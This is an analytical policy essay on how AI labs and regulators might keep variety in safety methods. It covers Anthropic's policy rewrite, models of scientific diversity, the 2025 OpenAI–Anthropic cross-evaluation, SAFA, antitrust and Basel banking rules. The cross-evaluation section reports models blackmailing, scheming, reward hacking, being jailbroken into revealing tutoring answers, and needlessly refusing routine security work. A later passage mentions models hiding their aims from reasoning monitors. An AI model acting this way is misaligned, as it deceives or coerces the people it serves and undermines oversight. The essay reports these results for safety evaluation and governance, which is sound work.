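But the rewrite also looks like a way out of a commitment that was becoming commercially difficult, because competition was intense when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Weighing risks against benefits leaves more to the company's judgement than a fixed rule does, and the company has a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic could have published better reports and still kept the promise.

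The change seems to improve what Anthropic discloses but also release it from some of its promises. A lab can loosen its framework alone by editing it, whereas a new kind of safeguard or test may need new staff, tools and reviewers. Path dependence could therefore make it harder for labs to replace their thresholds with something better, while doing little to stop them from weakening the ones they have. Labs can also tighten their frameworks, as Google DeepMind did with its new "tracked" level, but adding to an existing system of thresholds is easier than starting again.

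The first few independent reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports should make it easier to judge the rewritten policy. If a reviewer concludes that a model is too dangerous to release as planned, and Anthropic delays it or adds safeguards, the new policy will have served part of the old commitment's purpose. If Anthropic releases the model anyway but publishes the review, the public will at least know that the company overruled the reviewer.

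## Learning from labs that do things differently

An outside reviewer may be able to tell Anthropic whether its rewritten policy is working, but will find it much harder to judge whether a very different policy would have worked better. Some lab has to try the other policy to find out. When nobody knows which practice is best, labs that try several can learn more than labs that all try the same one. Philosophers of science have studied this problem among researchers, who also have to choose their methods before anyone knows which will succeed.

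### Why some researchers should back the weaker method

In the early 1990s, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community can do better if some members work on a method they think is less promising. Suppose ten researchers are trying to solve a problem and can use either of two methods. If n researchers work on a method, method A succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) and method B with probability 0.4 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ), so each extra researcher adds less to the chance of success than the one before.

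If all ten choose the better method, A, they have a 79.9% chance of solving the problem. If three of them use B instead, A's chance falls only to 79.4%, and B has a 35% chance. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 87%.

Researchers who care only about using the best method will all choose A. But suppose they want credit, and everyone working on a successful method is equally likely to get it. With seven researchers on A and three on B, each has about an 11% or 12% chance of credit, and nobody would gain by switching. Kitcher, and later Michael Strevens, suggested that science's habit of rewarding whoever succeeds first helps spread researchers across methods in this way.

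AI labs have a weaker incentive to work on different methods. Rivals can copy a safety method as soon as its inventor publishes it, and most customers wouldn't know which lab came up with it. If labs also avoid expensive methods, as Dung and Mai expect, they may all end up working on method A.

### How sharing results can mislead everyone

Kitcher's solution relies on scientists working on theories they believe are wrong. Zollman (2007) found in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* that both methods can also stay in use if researchers hear about fewer of one another's results.

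In his first example, four medical researchers must choose between an old treatment they understand well and a new one that might be better or worse. Each uses whichever treatment seems better to them. C and D think the new treatment is probably better, so they try it. It is better, but both happen to get mildly discouraging results. Such a result has a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so each result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4 / 0.6, or two-thirds.

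| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | Belief after hearing both results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 46% |

All four now prefer the old treatment. Since they learn nothing about the new one while using the old one, they will never discover their mistake. The chance of two such results in a row is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If D had known only her own result, her belief would have fallen to about 56%, and she would have kept using the new treatment and perhaps corrected the error.

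Zollman then simulated larger groups. Each researcher starts with a random belief, tries the treatment that seems better, and updates on the results of everyone they are connected to. In a "complete" network, everyone sees everyone's results. In a "cycle", the researchers form a ring and each sees only their two neighbours' results. A simulation ends when everyone has given up on the new treatment or everyone is almost certain that it is better.

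When the complete network reached the right answer, it did so sooner, but it settled on the wrong treatment more often. Groups of ten researchers settled on the better treatment about 89% of the time in the complete network and 97% of the time in the cycle. Zollman also compared every possible network of up to six people and found that networks with more connections tended to be less reliable. When only one person in a six-person group was still using the new treatment, a complete network was almost three times as likely as the most reliable network to abandon it in the next round.

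### When the problem is hard enough for this to matter

These simulations used a very difficult problem, in which the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. A researcher who tries the new treatment 1,000 times has about a 46% chance of seeing it succeed fewer than 500 times, which would be evidence against it. If it worked 52.5% of the time, that chance would be only 5%.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a much wider range of parameter values. For ten researchers with 1,000 trials each per round, the cycle's advantage was less than 2 percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in large groups. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the complete network was right 99.12% of the time and the cycle 100%,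 but the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network.

Rosenstock and her colleagues concluded that sharing less helps only when the options are similar, there are few researchers, and each round produces little data. In easier cases, it only slows everyone down. Consistent with this, *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) reports rare cases of agreement on the wrong answer, all in fully connected networks working on harder problems.

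Some of the labs' questions are easy in this sense. In Gray Swan's tests, some models engaged in reward hacking dozens of times as often as others, and labs could share all their results and still notice a difference that large. Other questions look much more like Zollman's. There are only about a dozen leading labs, serious failures are rare, and two safeguards might differ only slightly in how often they fail.

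Even then, secrecy is a poor solution. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that researchers could share all their data as long as some keep exploring the less popular option or everyone agrees on how much evidence to collect before rejecting it. Labs could likewise publish every result while one or two continue with an unpopular method for a fixed number of trials.

Another reason for openness is that labs have a commercial interest in what other people believe about their methods. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) models a company that tries to sway scientists with biased data, and finds that the scientists do best when they are highly connected to one another. A lab that heard only from its closest partner would be easier to mislead than one that could see every lab's results.

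Variety also has a drawback. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2023) warns that whatever keeps scientists trying different things can also stop them from agreeing quickly on something that works. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) finds that either limited information or stubborn researchers can preserve variety long enough to be useful, but a group with both may never agree. If one lab's fix clearly prevents a serious harm, the others shouldn't spend years exploring alternatives before they adopt it.

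*Better than Best* compares simulated groups whose members always copy the best solution they know of with groups whose members copy any solution better than their own. The second kind can end up ahead because its members keep a wider range of solutions in use. A lab with a weak testing programme could therefore learn from the second- or third-best lab instead of the leader and still improve.

### What has to be true for labs to learn from variety

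In Zollman's model, every trial produces a result that others can see, everyone measures success in the same way, and researchers lose only time when a trial fails. AI labs can't assume that any of these conditions hold for them.

Labs may not publish their failures, which can make a useless safety technique look effective. Suppose five labs try such a technique, and each has a 20% chance of getting a result that makes it look effective. If only labs with good results publish, there is a 67% chance that readers will see at least one success and no failures. If all five publish, readers will probably see at most one success among the five results and be properly sceptical.

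Rare catastrophes are even harder to learn from. Suppose five labs use a safeguard that has a 1% chance of allowing a catastrophe each year, and five others use one with a 0.1% chance. The second safeguard is ten times safer. But over ten years, the chance that no lab has a catastrophe is

0.99⁵⁰ × 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 58%

In that case both safeguards have perfect records, and the labs can't tell from experience which is better. If a catastrophe does happen, it will probably be at a lab with the worse safeguard, and the other labs will learn something from it. But people will already have been harmed, perhaps so badly that no later improvement could make up for it. Trial and error is therefore a terrible way to find out which safeguard prevents a pandemic, even though it works well for improving products.

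Labs can get around part of this problem by studying smaller failures. If one filter lets through 10% of simulated attacks and another 5%, testing each with 1,000 attacks would show about 100 failures for the first and 50 for the second, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The labs would have an answer within days, without anyone getting hurt. But a filter's record against simulated attacks may not predict how it does against a determined attacker, especially one who uses a method the testers didn't think of. Testers from another lab may think of different methods.

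### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's released models. They published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both labs ran the same tests on their own models for comparison, and each relaxed some of its outer safety filters for the other.

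Anthropic tested whether models flattered users, helped with harmful requests, or acted against the people in charge of them. It mostly did this by having an AI agent play a user in long, invented situations and having Claude Opus 4 score the conversations. OpenAI tested whether models obeyed their developer's instructions over a user's, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts, or schemed.

| Test | Run by | Result |
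|---|---|---|
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70%. The OpenAI reasoning models refused far less but gave more false answers |
| Protecting a secret password | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| 13 tasks that tempt a model to scheme | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, with almost no difference between the companies overall |
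| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | High scores in about 4% of conversations for o3 and under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
| Harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often more willing to help than o3 or the Claude models |
| Blackmail in an invented company | Anthropic | 9% of attempts for o3 and 1% for o4-mini, in a modified version of the test |

OpenAI and Anthropic measured different kinds of refusal, which is why their results seem to conflict. In OpenAI's test, the Claude models refused much more than o3, tending to decline when they weren't sure of a fact. In Anthropic's test, o3 refused more than Sonnet 4, sometimes declining harmless work, such as routine computer security tasks, because it looked risky. Someone with only one of these tests could easily have concluded that one company's models were more cautious overall.

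OpenAI's factual tests also showed the drawbacks of each approach. When asked about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones. On a second set of questions, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was roughly the same for o3 and both Claude models. The main difference there was how often the models guessed, and whether it is better to guess more often depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

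Another test had the models act as maths tutors who mustn't give away the answer. Sonnet 4 and o3 did best, but they failed in different ways. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority or sympathy, such as a message about a blind student, but was more likely to fail when told that the rules had changed. With o3 it was the other way round. This is direct evidence that two labs' models can have different weaknesses, though some tricks worked on nearly all the models tested. The most effective trick, a calm request from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor, worked on all but one.

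#### What the labs learned

OpenAI said that the exercise confirmed its finding that reasoning models did better on many safety tests. It also valued the unfamiliar scenarios, such as Anthropic's tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. Anthropic said that OpenAI's results gave it new evidence about its own models, and that it learned how to improve its tests by running them on OpenAI's models. Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models.

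That last judgement is fairly credible because Anthropic had no commercial reason to make it. The scoring model was also Anthropic's own, and AI judges tend to favour models that resemble themselves.

Neither lab meant the figures as a precise ranking. Anthropic's testing software was designed for Claude and required OpenAI's models to use tools in an unfamiliar way, so GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of conversations. Most of OpenAI's scheming tasks came from attempts to make its own smaller reasoning models misbehave, so the tasks might have missed weaknesses specific to Claude.

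Automatic grading caused problems too. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, a landlord who disliked families and disabled people asked how to turn them away without breaking the law. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which explained how to choose tenants lawfully. After checking many such cases by hand, OpenAI concluded that grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and its own reasoning models on that test, so a lab that saw only the scores would have overestimated the gap.

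The exercise covered models that were already on sale, so neither lab's findings could delay a release. The labs also remained rivals. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier that August over an alleged breach of its terms of service. Bowman and colleagues expect closely coordinated tests to remain a small part of Anthropic's work because they take so much organising, and think labs can reach more people by publishing their test materials for anyone to use.

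### A practice that spread and one that met resistance

Labs can also learn by watching one another. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a "model card" with each model. The card would describe what the model was for and how well it worked, with separate results for different groups of people. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic later published model cards or the longer system cards that developed from them.

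Model cards were easy to copy. A lab could see exactly what another had published, write its own card with little effort, and leave out anything it wanted to keep secret. Their spread is therefore little evidence of how well they work. Labs choose what goes into their cards, so two cards may report different tests.

Text watermarking met more resistance. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, which lets software recognise the text later. Google began watermarking text from its Gemini app in May 2024. That August, OpenAI said it had not released its own watermark because people could remove it by translating the text or having another model reword it. OpenAI also worried that it might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a language that isn't their first. The Wall Street Journal had reported another possible reason, an OpenAI survey in which nearly 30%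 of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

Google then published a trial with about 20 million Gemini responses, in which users rated watermarked and ordinary text about equally. This was useful evidence that watermarks needn't make writing worse. But the trial didn't address OpenAI's stated objections, and it couldn't show how many customers would leave if they knew about the watermark. To give OpenAI a reason to change its mind, Google would have had to measure how often people removed the watermark or how often readers treated honest writers unfairly.

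### Measuring different methods in the same way

Labs often can't learn from one another's methods because each lab measures its results differently. Suppose lab A reports that its filter blocks 95% of attacks, and lab B reports 90%. If each lab chose its own attacks and B chose harder ones, these figures don't show that A's filter is better.

| | Lab A's filter | Lab B's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Easy attacks blocked | 99% | 99% |
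| Hard attacks blocked | 59% | 76.5% |
| Share of hard attacks in the lab's own test | 10% | 40% |
| Score on the lab's own test | 95% | 90% |
| Score on a common test, half of it hard | 79% | 88% |

Without the common test, other labs might copy A's filter, and B might even abandon the better method. The test lets labs learn from the difference between the two filters. They don't have to build their filters the same way to use the test, and if they did, they would learn nothing about which method is better.

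Giving the same test to different labs' models can also reveal problems with the standard that labs are aiming for. Participants in a research programme at Anthropic, working with the company Thinking Machines Lab, generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, and so did models from the same company. These disagreements, which would not have appeared with only one model, helped the researchers find contradictions and ambiguities in a model specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave.

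OpenAI and Anthropic each designed their own tests and ran them on both companies' models, so the results within each test were at least roughly comparable. Other labs could do the same without first agreeing on a single best test, though they would still need to keep some tests private until they had used them.

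## Who sets common standards and how much freedom they leave

OpenAI and Anthropic could learn from each other's tests without agreeing on a method. A law or an industry standard is less flexible because it has to specify something every lab must do. How much labs' practices can still differ depends on what the rule requires and who writes it.

### One requirement in three forms

A regulator that wants to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons could prescribe a method, prescribe a result or require disclosure.

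| Form | The requirement | What the lab can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Install a filter of a named type, and have ten biologists attack it for a week before release | Almost nothing |
| Result | Block at least 95% of a set of test attacks | Any safeguards that reach 95% |
| Disclosure | Publish what safeguards the model has, how the lab tested them and what it found | The safeguards, the tests and the level of protection |

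An inspector can easily check whether a lab follows the method rule by asking for the biologists' records. But a lab could follow the rule with a filter that the biologists get past half the time, and a lab with something better than a filter would still have to install one.

Under the result rule, labs can use safeguards that fail in different conditions, but they must all accept the same measurement. Someone has to choose the test attacks, and labs that know the attacks in advance can build safeguards that stop those and little else. The rule also doesn't work if nobody can measure the result, as when a model might be hiding its aims.

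A disclosure rule can work even when nobody knows what good safeguards look like, but it sets no minimum level of protection. A lab whose safeguards stop only 40% of attacks complies by publishing that figure, and the public has to hope that customers, investors or courts will object.

### Where existing rules fall

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) mixes the three forms. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with comments from more than 1,000 participants. Signing is voluntary, but labs that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. ISO's international standards set out how an organisation should manage risk.

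| Rule | What it requires | Form |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, risk tiers | The lab defines its own tiers of risk, which must be measurable and include one that the model hasn't reached | Method, but the lab sets the height |
| EU Code, security | The lab uses a list of security measures, or others that achieve the same objectives | Result, with a suggested method |
| EU Code, evaluation | Independent outside evaluators test the model, with some exceptions | Method |
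| EU Code, incidents | The lab reports serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Disclosure |
| SB 53, frameworks | A large developer publishes a safety framework and follows it | Disclosure, plus keeping its own promises |
| SB 53, incidents | The developer reports critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Disclosure |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation sets up a process for assessing AI risk that gives consistent results | Method, for management only |

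The security clause in the EU Code allows useful variety. A lab with unusual computer systems can replace a listed measure if the substitute does the same job.

SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors, but it doesn't set the thresholds themselves. A lab that breaks its own framework violates the law, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This could discourage ambitious promises, because a lab that promises ten tests and runs nine breaks the law even though it runs more tests than a lab that promises only three and completes them. A lab can change its framework, as long as it publishes any important change within 30 days and explains the reason.

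New York and Illinois have rules like California's. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

ISO standards leave labs the most freedom over safety itself. ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, tells an organisation to identify its risks, analyse them, decide which are acceptable and treat the rest. A mine or a hospital could follow the same steps. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared such standards with the labs' frameworks and found the standards systematic but often abstract, and too slow to keep up with advanced AI. ISO normally reviews each standard every five years. The paper recommends combining the standards' rigour with the more specific content of the frameworks. Until someone does, a certificate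 can show that a lab has a process for managing risk, but little about whether its models are safe.

The White House accord of September 2026 gives six companies the same layers of control, but their auditors may check quite different things. The companies promised internal evaluations, an external audit and a review by the board, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

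The Paris call of November commits its signatories to common technical standards and some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere among the ten companies that signed. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

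### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The three-lab standards body grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he called for an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful models before release. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

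The labs had first wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves first. This account comes from unnamed sources in a September report by The Information, which Li (李) summarises in Chinese in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The proposed name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

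The working group discussed four main jobs for SAFA:

- It would support outside testing of models before release.
- It would set rules for how labs report safety and security incidents.
- It would spell out how labs should carry out promises they have already made.
- It would accredit independent auditors.

These jobs leave different amounts of freedom. Incident rules are a form of disclosure. Accreditation limits which auditors labs may use but needn't specify how those auditors work. Support for testing could leave evaluators free to design their own tests, or it could become a fixed list of tests that every lab has to run.

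The group hadn't decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The US government already has a testing centre in the Commerce Department, but some members doubted that it had the resources to do enough. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) supports that doubt. The centre, recently renamed CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

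SAFA would also overlap with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) says the Forum aims to promote safety research, standards and best practices. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and members later agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. According to Li, the planners wanted SAFA to have more power to carry out its standards and perhaps to take part in testing. The membership rules were still undecided. The first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and most developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, but SAFA could apply its standards to them later if their models became capable enough.

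The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. American law requires almost every broker who deals with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel its members, and a government agency has to approve FINRA's rules. SAFA would have none of this backing at first. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that the labs hadn't set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

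The labs hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In October one news aggregator reported a formal launch, but neither the labs nor any established news organisation appears to have confirmed it, so in early December 2026 SAFA was still best regarded as a plan. Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August, though The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes him as Google DeepMind's chair and says he intends to spend more time on policy.

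### Should the largest labs write the rules?

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere's later decision to sign the Paris call, which promises common standards, suggests that he was sincere.

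Companies have misused safety standards in this way before. In 1980, the National Fire Protection Association was about to vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic pipes for wiring. Makers of steel pipes, who stood to lose business, recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers could block it this way even if nobody who wrote the code was corrupt. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled that they weren't immune from antitrust law.

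Even a sensible standard can favour large companies if it costs every company about the same. If a programme of tests and audits costs $20 million a year, it takes up 0.1% of revenue for a lab with sales of $20 billion and 5% for one with sales of $400 million.

The labs' answer is to exempt smaller companies. The framework Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This largely meets the objection about cost, but it doesn't give smaller companies a say in rules that will apply to them if they grow. Hassabis also reasonably argues for industry funding because testing needs expensive experts and computing power, but the companies that pay needn't control the votes.

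Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the labs' safety concerns are genuine. He also thinks commercial motives matter, since cheaper open models threaten the labs' business. One estimate put the best open models only about four months behind the leading closed ones. If both motives are present, it would be more useful to check whether a proposed rule prevents harm and places a burden on developers that outsiders consider fair than to ask which motive is the real one.

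#### Open models

A rule can exclude open models without mentioning them. If every developer must monitor its users and be able to withdraw its models, a developer can't comply when people run its model on their own computers. A rule that specifies a result is fairer. It might require that a determined novice can't get help from the model with a pathogen, and the developer of an open model could try to meet that requirement by keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

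Some open models might still fail, because users can remove safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. That would be a good reason to restrict them, but a rule written as if every model runs on its maker's servers would exclude open models before anyone assessed those risks. SAFA's founders could avoid this problem by giving open-model developers a vote before the first standards are final.

#### Antitrust

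American antitrust law treats an agreement between competitors to limit output as a very serious violation. Courts are more tolerant of joint standards and usually weigh their benefits against any harm to competition. Labs that agree on how to test a filter therefore face much less legal risk than labs that agree to release fewer models.

The public argument has often mixed coordination on safety with a coordinated slowdown. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that labs could coordinate on safety, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in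 *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, replied that the labs' safety talks didn't need an antitrust waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Miller, a lawyer, agrees in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

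The legal risk is real, however. Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let labs share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. The exemption would protect much of the incident reporting planned for SAFA without allowing the labs to agree on when to release models. Common tests probably don't need an exemption if outsiders can see how the labs chose them.

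#### Public law

A private standards body might also make legislators feel less need to act. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about AI by setting up a new organisation.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for laws. OpenAI supports a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and has said it is open to a separate Senate proposal. Anthropic has written its own bill. It would require outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to review every large developer. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

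But a lab can support a law that weakens others. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of catastrophe through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. The catastrophe would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's defenders could reply that vague powers are worse. According to the advocacy group ARI (2026), the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of advanced models on criteria it hadn't specified.

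Private standards can also become part of public law. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the lab takes account of "industry-consensus best practices". Any that SAFA publishes would presumably count, even though the largest labs would have written them. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* argues that governments should accept the labs' offer of standards and add the enforcement it lacks. In the United States, that would be up to Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what the party will do about AI and that the states may move faster.

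### What happened when banks shared a rulebook

Bank regulators have much more experience of common standards, and it isn't all encouraging. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed on how much capital a bank must have to absorb losses:

capital required = 8% × risk weight × value of the asset

The committee gave lower risk weights to assets it considered safer. By the early 2000s American regulators had also given a low weight to top-rated securities made from bundles of mortgages, and the second Basel agreement did much the same.

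| Asset | Risk weight | Amount a bank could hold with $8 of capital | Loss that would use up the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company loans | 100% | $100 | 8% |
| Home mortgages | 50% | $200 | 4% |
| Top-rated mortgage securities | 20% | $500 | 1.6% |

A bank could hold five times as much in top-rated mortgage securities as in company loans, so banks in many countries had the same reason to buy them. When American house prices fell, the banks lost money at the same time.

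Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014) that the common Basel rules for banks had increased the risk they were supposed to reduce. An error in one country's rules would mainly have harmed that country's banks, but an error in the Basel rules pushed banks everywhere towards the same mistake. She also doubted that regulators could know the best rule in advance, because financial markets change too quickly.

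Romano proposed keeping the Basel rules but letting a country depart from them unless an advance review found that the change would endanger the wider financial system. Reviewers would then check the results periodically and end the departure if it seemed dangerous. Other countries would learn from it either way.

Defenders of harmonisation reply that the Basel rules are minimums, so countries can already be stricter. They add that without the rules, banks from lenient countries could lend more cheaply and put pressure on regulators elsewhere. The rules, they argue, were only one cause of the crisis, along with reckless lending and poor credit ratings.

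Freedom to choose their own methods also made banks' results harder for the public to compare. The second Basel agreement let large banks calculate some risk weights with their own models. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked banks to assess the same hypothetical loans and found large differences. A bank that reported capital of 10% of its risk-weighted assets might have reported anything from about 8% to 12% if it had judged the loans as other banks did.

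After the crisis, the committee raised the capital requirements and added a simpler rule that a large bank's capital must be at least 3% of its total exposures, whatever their risk weights. A large bank with $8 of capital could then hold at most about $267 of mortgage securities, instead of $500. Banks still shared a common rulebook, but it now included a second measure that would work even if the risk weights were wrong. This partly answers Romano, because it shows that a common standard can contain some variety.

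Her idea of permitted departures could work for AI labs, but a lab should be able to depart only from the prescribed method, not from the required result. This limit is needed because a lab may simply want to save money, whereas a national regulator that asks for a departure has its own banking system to protect. The lab could state what it will do instead, how reviewers would know if this was worse, and when the trial will end. The EU Code's security clause is already close to this, though it has no fixed trial period.

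### Floors, common measures and review dates

A safety floor sets a minimum and lets labs choose their own practices above it. ARI proposes one for the United States. The federal government would hold every large developer's published framework to minimum standards, which could never be lowered.

A rule against lowering the minimum safety standard would stop labs from lobbying for weaker protection. But the rule could be harmful if the standard prescribed a method. Suppose the law required labs to watch for deception by reading a model's written reasoning, and models then learned to keep their aims out of that reasoning. The requirement would cost labs money, catch very little and be hard to repeal. It would be safer to forbid lowering the level of protection but let the methods change.

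Such a floor pairs naturally with a common test that lets labs build their safeguards in different ways. Such a test suits filters and the security of model weights, because testers can try to break through and count how often they succeed. For hidden aims in models and other dangers that nobody can yet measure, regulators can do little more than require labs to disclose what they tried and what they found.

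Review dates protect against a standard written too early, but how well they work depends on what happens if the reviewers do nothing. The EU plans to review its Code at least every two years, but the old text stays in place until someone agrees on a new one. California's technology department must recommend changes each year to the definitions of who SB 53 covers, but the legislature can ignore the recommendations. With a sunset clause, a rule expires unless legislators renew it. This makes a bad rule harder to ignore, but legislators might also let a good one lapse because they are busy or deadlocked. ARI's proposal has a nine-year sunset, which is long for an industry that replaces its models within months. Technical details probably need much shorter terms than the duty to have safeguards at all.

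### Verifiers that compete for customers

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more radical way to keep variety. The government would set a required result, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident. It would then license several private regulators, each with its own way of achieving that result. Every lab would have to hire one of them but could choose which. The government would check the regulators' work and take away the licence of any that fell short.

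A single public regulator usually uses one method at a time. In this market, one verifier might test models by attacking them, and another by examining their internal computations. If one found a cheaper or more reliable method, it would win customers, and the others would have to improve.

California's SB 813 would have set up a voluntary system. Under the bill as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models. Developers with a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage, which would have given them a reason to seek whichever certificate was easiest to get.

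The main danger of letting labs choose their verifiers is that a lab that wants to release its model may prefer the verifier most likely to approve it. Even if every verifier is honest, a lab that can keep asking verifiers until one approves has a better chance of getting a dangerous model through. Similarly, a lab could get reports from several evaluators and publish only the most favourable one.

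A rule that a lab must choose its verifier before the review and publish the result would prevent this. It wouldn't stop verifiers from becoming lenient to attract customers. Suppose leniency brings a verifier an extra $3 million a year, and losing its licence would cost it $20 million. Leniency stops paying only when the yearly chance of getting caught is above

3 / 20 = 15%

If the government waits for an accident to reveal a bad review, the verifier will usually have little chance of being caught. If the government instead repeats 10% of all reviews, chosen at random, a verifier that carries out five lenient reviews a year has a 41% chance of being caught that year, assuming a repeat always reveals the problem. To repeat reviews, the government needs good testers of its own. An agency with the $10 million budget of the current US testing centre would struggle to repeat many reviews of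 the largest models.

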